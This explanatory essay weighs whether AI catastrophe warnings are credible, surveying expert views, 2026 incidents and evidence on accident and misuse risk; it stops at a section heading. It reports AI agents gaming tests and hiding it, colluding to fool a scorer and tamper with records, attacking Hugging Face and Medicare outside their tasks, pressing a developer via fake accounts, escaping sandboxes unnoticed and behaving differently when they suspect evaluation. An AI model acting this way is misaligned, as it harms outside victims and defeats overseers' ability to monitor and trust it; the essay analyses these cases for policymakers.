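# Are AI catastrophe scenarios overblown, and how can policymakers tell credible warnings from alarmism?

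## What is meant by an AI catastrophe, and what do the two sides claim?

An AI catastrophe is an event or process in which artificial intelligence (AI) causes millions of deaths or comparable damage to society. Some of the researchers and executives who build the most capable AI systems say the technology could do this, and could even end human life. Others, including prominent researchers, call the idea a fantasy, a distraction from existing harms, or a sales pitch. Policymakers have to decide whom to believe, and few of them have technical training.

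### The vocabulary

*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on that scale. *Existential risk* is its extreme end, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered plague that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it and could recover. Someone who shows that humanity would survive has therefore not ruled out a catastrophe.

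Much of the worry concerns *AI agents*, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with more than 100 expert contributors, adds that agents work "with little to no human oversight". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same words in its definition.

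*Misalignment* is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers intended. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives a small example. Developers trained a system to collect as many points as it could in a computer race, assuming this would teach it to win. Instead, it learned to go round in circles collecting points, because the reward didn't match the intended task. The fear is that a *superintelligence*, a system that greatly exceeds human thinking in virtually every field, could have the same fault and might be able to stop people from correcting it.

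A person's *p(doom)* is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The figures often come without a date or an exact definition, which makes them hard to compare. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, while Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance to a different event, that things go "really, really badly". Axios also notes that people inside AI labs can use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear something more like a measured failure rate.

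Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguish three ways a catastrophe could happen. Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers and users did not intend. Misuse risk is harm from people deliberately using AI for malicious or unethical ends. Structural risk is harm that arises because AI changes the incentives and environment in which people, firms and states act, even if no system fails and nobody intends harm. Other writers use similar categories under different names. Bengio and colleagues list malfunctions, malicious use and systemic risks, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misalignment, misuse and structural risks as common categories.

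### Possible, plausible, probable, actionable

A good deal of the quarrel comes from people answering claims that their opponents did not make. At least four are in play.

A catastrophe is *possible* if nothing we know rules it out. Possibility alone should not persuade anyone to spend money. A catastrophe is *plausible* if someone can describe, step by step, how it would happen without contradicting what we know about machines, people and institutions. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find extinction through loss of control over AI plausible, while others think that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A catastrophe is *probable* if its chance is substantial, which is what people dispute when they argue over 1% or 50%. It is *actionable* with respect to a given policy if that policy, at that level of risk,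 does more good than harm. That depends on the policy's drawbacks as much as on the size of the danger. A one-in-a-hundred chance might easily justify compulsory inspections but not a worldwide ban.

Two commentaries accept that smarter-than-human AI could be dangerous but give opposite advice. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (the British government body that tests advanced AI), thinks there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of such AI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) says this number is not precise and calls for a pause in AI development now. A July 2025 Brookings commentary also accepts that building superintelligence would be "extremely risky" until researchers make progress on misalignment, but it advises policymakers and researchers to devote most of their time and energy to more urgent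 harms.

The two sides disagree mainly about timing. The Brookings argument for delay rested on the premise that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary human technician. That premise no longer holds. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off and a setup error gave them extra access. These findings don't prove Irving's 50% or show that a pause would work, but a case for waiting now needs support other than the claim that the danger is distant.

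People who doubt catastrophe scenarios can still support action on AI safety. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) does not expect AI to exterminate anyone on its own initiative, but still sees "tremendous value" in political solutions and industry cooperation on AI safety. A person can also think disaster is probable without having a policy to offer. Forlini (2026) makes this complaint about one of the warnings of September 2026 in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

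### From the extinction statement to the alarm of 2026

The idea is much older than today's systems. In 1965 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The idea became a matter for governments in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

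The sentence carried weight because of who signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the two most cited computer scientists, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, largely by design. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as opening up discussion and making it common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. It is therefore good evidence that concern reached well beyond a fringe in 2023, but poor evidence of how likely the signatories thought extinction was.

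For a while governments followed. Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and another summit met in Seoul in May 2024. The focus shifted at the third summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, which the French hosts named the AI *Action* Summit. US Vice President JD Vance said there that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Tech Brew, 2025). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported that safety seemed to have vanished from the official documents, though it was still actively discussed at the side events. Some 61 countries and regional blocs signed the closing declaration. The United States and Britain refused, for unrelated reasons, and days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Some observers welcomed the shift, including MacCarthy (2025),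 who saw a chance to marginalise "the so-called existential risks of AI" once and for all.

The Paris summit reflected a change in politics rather than a scientific verdict. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the capabilities of the leading models as having grown enormously since Bletchley, and the risks as having grown with them. France wanted investment and announced commitments of more than €109 billion, while the US government wanted to keep its lead.

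The alarm returned on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

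That estimate is more definite than most p(doom) figures because it specifies an outcome and a period, but it is still a personal judgement, and the post gave no calculation to support it. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which cites BBC reporting, Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" but was worried about systems that might soon develop and improve themselves.

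Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term. Because he had been relatively optimistic, his change of mind is perhaps more informative than another warning from a committed pessimist.

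Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, while President Trump and the Speaker of the House dismissed fears of catastrophe. In a poll of about 2,300 people that Franzen cites, 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, though critics have accused the polling firm of asking leading questions about AI. By November, the unease had spread among specialists too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

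### Who holds which view

Views on AI catastrophe fall along a range, though dividing them into two sides is convenient. People in the middle often have more in common with each other than with others on their supposed side.

People at one end of the debate think catastrophe is the default outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't put a percentage on it. New Humanist quotes him in its Winter 2025 edition as saying, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", where "it" is superintelligence. This is a conditional claim, so someone could accept it while doubting that anyone will build superintelligence soon. Irving, who puts the odds of catastrophe at even, is fairly close to this position.

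Bengio is the best-known person to hold the view that the risk is serious but uncertain. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the past year, when researchers began to see early signs of deception and cheating in advanced models. He concluded that "we can't be in total denial about those risks", a much weaker claim than a prediction of doom. Hubinger belongs roughly in this group too. His estimate of somewhat above 10% is far higher than the risk people accept when they fly, but it still makes survival the more likely outcome.

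Franzen is among those who expect AI to cause real harm but not human extinction. In this view, the danger is that people will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others. Franzen believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that humanity would have other powerful AI systems to fight back with. Someone who holds this view may still fear a catastrophe caused by misuse, so officials who take it as general reassurance misunderstand it.

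The most extreme skeptics regard the fear itself as a myth. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put p(doom) below the odds of an asteroid strike and called "BS" on the whole debate, according to New Humanist. Other critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI are hyping their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them as the dominant firms, a charge that Axios reports without endorsing. The alleged motive is relevant because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market flotation when Hubinger posted. But a financial interest is only a reason to check a claim, not proof that it is false, and both sides have such interests. Meta also had money at stake when LeCun was dismissing the risk, and Brookings discloses that Meta is one of its donors, while stating that donations do not influence its findings.

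### Why the official cannot simply wait

This leaves officials with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

Their own report shows how quickly the evidence goes out of date. It came out in February 2026 and drew on material published before December 2025, when agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of a set of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The two measures are not the same, but an official who relied on the best available summary would have had an outdated picture within the year. Conclusive proof that AI can cause human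 extinction would also arrive too late to be of use to anyone. Irving therefore argues that governments must act before the experts settle their disputes.

This does not mean that policymakers should act on every warning. Some warnings are premature. The writer Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 of a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. Others are too vague to check, a fault that Axios found in the warnings of September 2026 even while urging Congress to take them seriously. Emergency measures also carry dangers. New Humanist warns that frightened legislators could pass rushed laws that outlast the panic, and cites a proposal for worldwide monitoring of computing power whose proponents conceded that it could "entrench authoritarian regimes". A government that fully heeds this warning cannot also adopt the immediate pause that Irving wants.

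## Could an AI system cause a catastrophe that nobody intended?

For a misaligned AI system to cause a catastrophe by accident, five things have to be true. The system has learned a goal other than the one its makers intended. It is capable enough to pursue that goal through long tasks. It has access to important systems. People don't notice what it is doing, or they notice and can't correct it. The harm grows until recovery is impossible. If any of these is false, there is no catastrophe, though there may still be a good deal of damage.

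Multiplying separate guesses for each of the five links will tend to understate the risk that the whole chain holds. If the links were independent and each had a 50% chance of holding, all five would hold about 3% of the time; at 80% each, the figure would be 33%. These numbers are only illustrations, and the links are probably not independent. People give more capable systems more access because they are more useful, and more capable systems are also harder to supervise, so rising capability makes several links more likely to hold.

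The evidence is much better for some links than for others. In the table, "observed" means the link has happened to real people or systems, and "conjectural" means people have argued for it but nobody has seen it.

| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Unintended goal | Observed for narrow goals, such as passing a test by cheating. Conjectural for a lasting goal at odds with human interests. |
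| Capability | Observed for operations lasting days. Conjectural for defeating a determined human response. |
| Access | Observed for company and government computers. Conjectural for systems whose failure could kill millions. |
| Failure to notice or correct | Observed as delays of months. Evasion of AI monitors on request observed only in tests. Permanent loss of control conjectural. |
| Harm past recovery | Conjectural. No real-world instance. |

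### How a system learns the wrong goal

Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their goals into them line by line. In *reinforcement learning*, the system attempts a task many times, a scorer marks each attempt, and training adjusts the system to make whatever scored well more likely, without checking why it scored well.

The score used in training may be a poor measure of what the developers wanted, as in the computer race where circling earned more points than winning. But a system can also learn the wrong goal when every score is correct. Suppose a company trains an assistant to resolve complaints, and in the training examples customers always stop writing once someone has fixed their problem. "Fix the problem" and "get the customer to stop writing" would earn identical scores, so training would not favor either goal. The company will find out which one the system learned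 only when the system meets a case where the two goals require different actions.

Cheating of this general kind is now common. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that systems which cheated in its tests knew that users did not want this, so they were not simply misunderstanding what users wanted. According to Constantin (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that five of the most capable models had all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

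The unintended goal in these cases is to get a passing mark, and it may well disappear when the task ends. That is far from a machine plotting against humanity. Nobody yet knows whether training could produce a broad goal that persists from one task to the next and that people would find abhorrent.

### Why a dull goal might lead to a large operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have argued that even a dull goal could make a capable system dangerous. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power, money and information, and very few are easier to reach once somebody has switched the system off or retrained it to do something else. A system that plans far enough ahead might therefore acquire resources and resist correction, whatever its final goal. Bostrom calls this *instrumental convergence*. The argument depends on the system being able to carry out long plans,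 but not on malice or a survival instinct.

An incident in July 2026 gives the argument some support. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems can exploit known flaws in software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They soon had a general-purpose way to cheat, but wrongly believed that the automated scorer would disqualify them for using it. So they organised projects to fool the scorer or tamper with the records, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. About 700 agents went on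 to attack Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents recognised that the attack fell outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway. Some gave capturing credentials or shared infrastructure as a reason, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter account of the same inquiry. They were seeking resources for a trivial goal, much as the theory predicts.

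Other details don't fit the popular picture of a rogue AI well. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. That is compatible with instrumental convergence, since survival is useful only as far as it serves the goal, but it hardly resembles a machine trying to preserve itself. The agents also seemed to try to deceive humans only rarely, and they directed nearly all their concealment at the scorer.

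The inquiry had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report. The logs were enormous, and the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read them, though the tools were often unreliable. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI called "highly persistent", and perhaps 5% came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. It seems fair to call it a major warning shot, but the July logs can't show whether it will be the last, because that depends on future systems.

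### What the agents were able to reach

Besides Hugging Face, the outside victims included Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent breached one of its data portals in June 2026, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

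The British government's testers at AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off and the internet available. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during other cybersecurity evaluations.

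The computers in these incidents hold data, and it is a large step from there to computers that control reactors or missiles. However, AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that agents may be used in critical national infrastructure and financial services, and that the potential harm grows with an agent's access. Keeping AI away from vital systems, a common suggestion, would help, but in several of these incidents the agent obtained access that nobody had decided to give it. A rule about what operators may connect to AI therefore protects a power grid only if the grid is also secure against agents that nobody connected to it.

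### Would people notice in time?

So far developers have noticed such incidents, though sometimes late. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August because its first search had missed the relevant records. At OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Competition between developers may also leave less time for checking.

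The usual safeguard is a monitor, often a second AI system that reads an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

One such property is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Monitors that read this reasoning are of little use when a model can solve a problem without writing it out. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes.

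AISI also asked models to try to escape a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a system can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in roughly one run in six. Its safeguards were off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The result is evidence that the model is able to escape undetected, but the test didn't measure how often a model would attempt this unprompted.

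People have been better at correcting problems with AI systems than at detecting them. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It then resumed most of its testing, as *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. There is no known case of people discovering a misbehaving AI system and being permanently unable to stop it.

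### The link with no real-world instance

No AI accident has yet caused irreversible harm on a catastrophic scale. In every incident described above, the victims stayed in business and the developers remained in control.

People who expect this link to hold one day point to several mechanisms. A system might copy itself to machines outside its developer's control, so that no single switch would stop it. It might do something irreversible, such as releasing a pathogen. Or a society might come to depend on a system so heavily that turning it off would kill many people. All of these scenarios are coherent, and none has happened. People also disagree about whether any of them could lead to extinction.

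The clean record is somewhat reassuring. If AI systems were already both hostile and competent, more than a thousand agents with days to work would presumably have done worse than look for clues about a scorer. But the record covers only systems from 2026 and earlier, and it offers little reassurance about more capable ones, because the first real instance of this link would be the catastrophe itself. Evidence for or against the link will have to come from near misses and from analysis of what kept them from becoming catastrophes.

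### Accidents with no wayward goal

An AI system could also do great harm by making a mistake while pursuing exactly the goal its makers intended. Such an accident can happen without the first link and without a highly capable system, if operators have built the AI into something important and the response to its error comes too slowly.

Ordinary software has already come close to causing a catastrophe that nobody intended. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms at an Ohio electricity company, and the failures that followed cut power to about 50 million people. In May 2010 automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by hundreds of billions of dollars within minutes, before prices largely recovered.

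None of these incidents involved modern AI, but they show how such an accident would unfold. They also show that the potential harm differs a good deal among the three sectors. A market crash is unlikely to kill millions of people directly, and a blackout would have to last for weeks across a very large area to do so. A mistaken nuclear launch could kill that many within hours. AI could make matters worse by acting faster than a supervisor can follow, and by putting copies of the same model, with the same flaw, in many places at once. The remedies are mostly familiar, such as manual overrides and independent backups, and officials can insist on them without taking a view about superintelligence.

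### Are these incidents artefacts of testing?

Skeptics reasonably object to much of this evidence. The worst behaviour came from hacking exercises in which developers had switched off safeguards and told the models to break into systems. In the July incident, some tasks could not be solved honestly. In the four incidents Anthropic disclosed, the model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that attacks a real company while believing the company is simulated has made a factual mistake, which is different from having bad goals. Models also learn from text full of stories about rogue machines, and may be imitating them.

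The incidents are a poor guide to how often ordinary AI use goes wrong. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that after finding the fourth case, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Most of those transcripts would have offered little opportunity for such an attack, and AI did much of the searching, but the result is still evidence against the idea that any agent left alone will start hacking.

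The objection is weaker as an argument that the behaviour doesn't matter. Impossible tasks, mistaken instructions and misconfigured networks are common in offices too. Belief in a simulation can't explain the July attack either, because the agents knew it was out of scope. If a system breaks into a hospital because it is imitating a villain from a story, the source of the behaviour matters a great deal to the engineers who have to remove it, but it makes hardly any difference to the victims.

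### How much a reassuring test is worth

The test results have recently improved. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This is compatible with AISI's 45%, because Anthropic measured how often the model used outside resources, while AISI measured how often it escaped undetected once it had agreed to try.

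Anthropic had already raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, published in September, because the incidents had made the company less certain. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the new rating, but complains that such marginal judgements are ultimately a matter of "vibes" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

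However, the model may have known it was being watched. AISI reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model could consider this without acting on it, but Anthropic's own audit, which looked inside the model for signs of what was driving its choices, linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these audit figures and also finds the company's wording unclear.

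Inspectors learn almost nothing from a safety test that dangerous models can recognise and usually pass. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If safe models always pass the test and dangerous ones pass one time in ten, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. If dangerous models instead recognise the test and pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers it only to about 9%.

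A model that treats its surroundings as a simulation may instead behave worse than it would in real use. Nobody seems to know which effect is larger. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic's published results for barely estimating the direction or size of the effect.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covered earlier models, argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly on the basis of tests. It lists as a limitation that models may have recognized the tests without Anthropic detecting it. If severe hidden misalignment were present throughout a model, the company claims only that catastrophic harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Outside scrutiny of the argument was limited because METR's reviewers worked from the report alone and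 Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

An official who receives a result like the 3.1% can ask the developer how often the model misbehaved when it showed signs of suspecting a test, and how often it misbehaved when it showed none. If the second rate is much higher, or if there were too few runs without such signs to calculate it, the overall figure should not reassure the official.

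## Could people use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose?

A perfectly obedient AI system could still contribute to a catastrophe if its user wanted one. This danger doesn't depend on AI having goals of its own, so some people who dismiss the risk of rogue AI, including Franzen, still worry about misuse.

People who wanted to kill millions have rarely been able to do it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a huge scale and had money and trained scientists. It tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, but as far as anyone knows they hurt nobody. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

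For AI to change that outcome, several conditions must all be met. A person, group or state must intend mass harm, and AI must help them do something they could not otherwise have done. They must get the materials or access they need, carry out the plan successfully, and cause harm that grows to a catastrophic scale before anyone contains it. An AI agent might handle every step between the intention and the damage in a cyberattack, but a biological attack still requires somebody to obtain supplies and do laboratory work.

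### What counts as help

Researchers use *uplift* to mean the difference between what someone can do with AI and what the same person could do without it. A chatbot that correctly answers a question about a dangerous virus provides almost no uplift if a search engine gives the same answer in ten minutes. But a chatbot could provide a lot of uplift even if nearly all its users fail, because raising their success rate from 1% to 5% would mean five times as many successes. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group that works without AI.

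Developers sometimes compare a new model with an existing one instead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Reflection's Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. The trial can't support the report's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift, because the result was not statistically significant and comparing two models can't show what either adds to an ordinary internet connection. Such comparisons can also miss a cumulative increase, since ten releases that each help novices slightly more than the one before could together help them a great deal more.

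### The Zero Energy test

The strongest evidence that AI can supply the skill for an attack comes from a hacking test that AISI reported in December 2026. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building the test's simulated company network, Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. The models had to take administrative control of the company's research systems without instructions on how to do it.

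*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

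Progress had been fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular with OpenAI, also reports a large improvement. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

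Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the conditions of the Zero Energy test favoured the attacker. The safeguards were off, and although the network ran automated protection software, no person or AI responded to alarms. One Windows security feature was off because it worked badly in the simulation. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines before reaching protected services, but a misconfigured router let them skip that step. The network was also small and, unusually for today, had no cloud services.

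These caveats make it hard to say how well the models would do against a well-defended company. A security team might well notice an intruder that spends 15 hours on its network. But many organisations have no such team, and attackers don't need to get into every network they try. AISI also tested the models only on their own, and did not measure how much they could help a skilled human attacker.

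### What attackers are doing with AI

On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers were using software designed to test defences by running AI agents through the steps of a break-in. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex.

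The agency also said "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agents were cheap, fast and exhaustive, but also noisy and so easy to detect, at least for now. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

This does not refute the AISI result, because the attacks show what criminals do with the tools they can get, while the Zero Energy test shows what two of the strongest models can do without safeguards. The NCSC attributes the attacks' low cost largely to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to other models bought from illegal resellers. How far the NCSC's reassurance still holds next year depends on how soon attackers get models similar to those in the test, without safeguards.

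At the start of November, officials were warning that AI was uncovering software flaws at a growing rate, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks.

### Can AI help a beginner make a virus?

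Biological weapons worry many experts more, because a disease can spread far beyond where someone releases it. The results of two experiments published in February 2026 seem at first to conflict.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on difficult biology problems that they solved on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The AI users also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that allowed a comparison, though the experts had at most 30 minutes for each question and the novices may have had longer. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

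The other experiment took place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without it.

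Those percentages represent four and five people, so they can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The researchers had expected far more people to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. AI perhaps gave a modest advantage, but the trial was too small to establish that.

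Earlier trials are inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of uplift, meaning how much a model helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial with 30 experts, and no evidence of it in a 2025 laboratory study with only eight participants. Another trial measured uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

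### What still stands in the way

The usual explanation for the gap between the two experiments is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people pick up at the bench and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. However, more than half of the participants without AI kept human cells alive and growing, a task that people had expected to depend heavily on such skill. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological threats, warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' inexperience to keep people safe (*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, 2026).

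Bad advice was another obstacle. SecureBio and the research institute RAND reviewed transcripts of the laboratory trial and found that the mid-2025 models had often given participants wrong information. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that models from 2026 do better. The trial is therefore weaker reassurance about today's models, but novices using them might still fail, because good advice is only part of what they need.

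The trial also left out some of the hardest steps. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. A real attacker would have to acquire equipment and supplies without attracting attention, make everything work together, and then produce and release something that spreads. AI can advise on these steps but can't remove the need for them. Suppliers and governments can make them harder, for example by screening orders for custom DNA, though Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to gaps in that screening.

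People with biology training may be a greater concern than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners do, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. It also cites a test of laboratory troubleshooting in which the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that experts can use AI agents to test far more biological designs than before.

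In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", CBS News reported. There were five cases, according to Gounder. The cases don't prove that any of the scientists wanted a weapon, because the same research can often serve medicine. But trials that recruit beginners provide little evidence of how much AI could help trained scientists like these.

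### Why downloadable models matter

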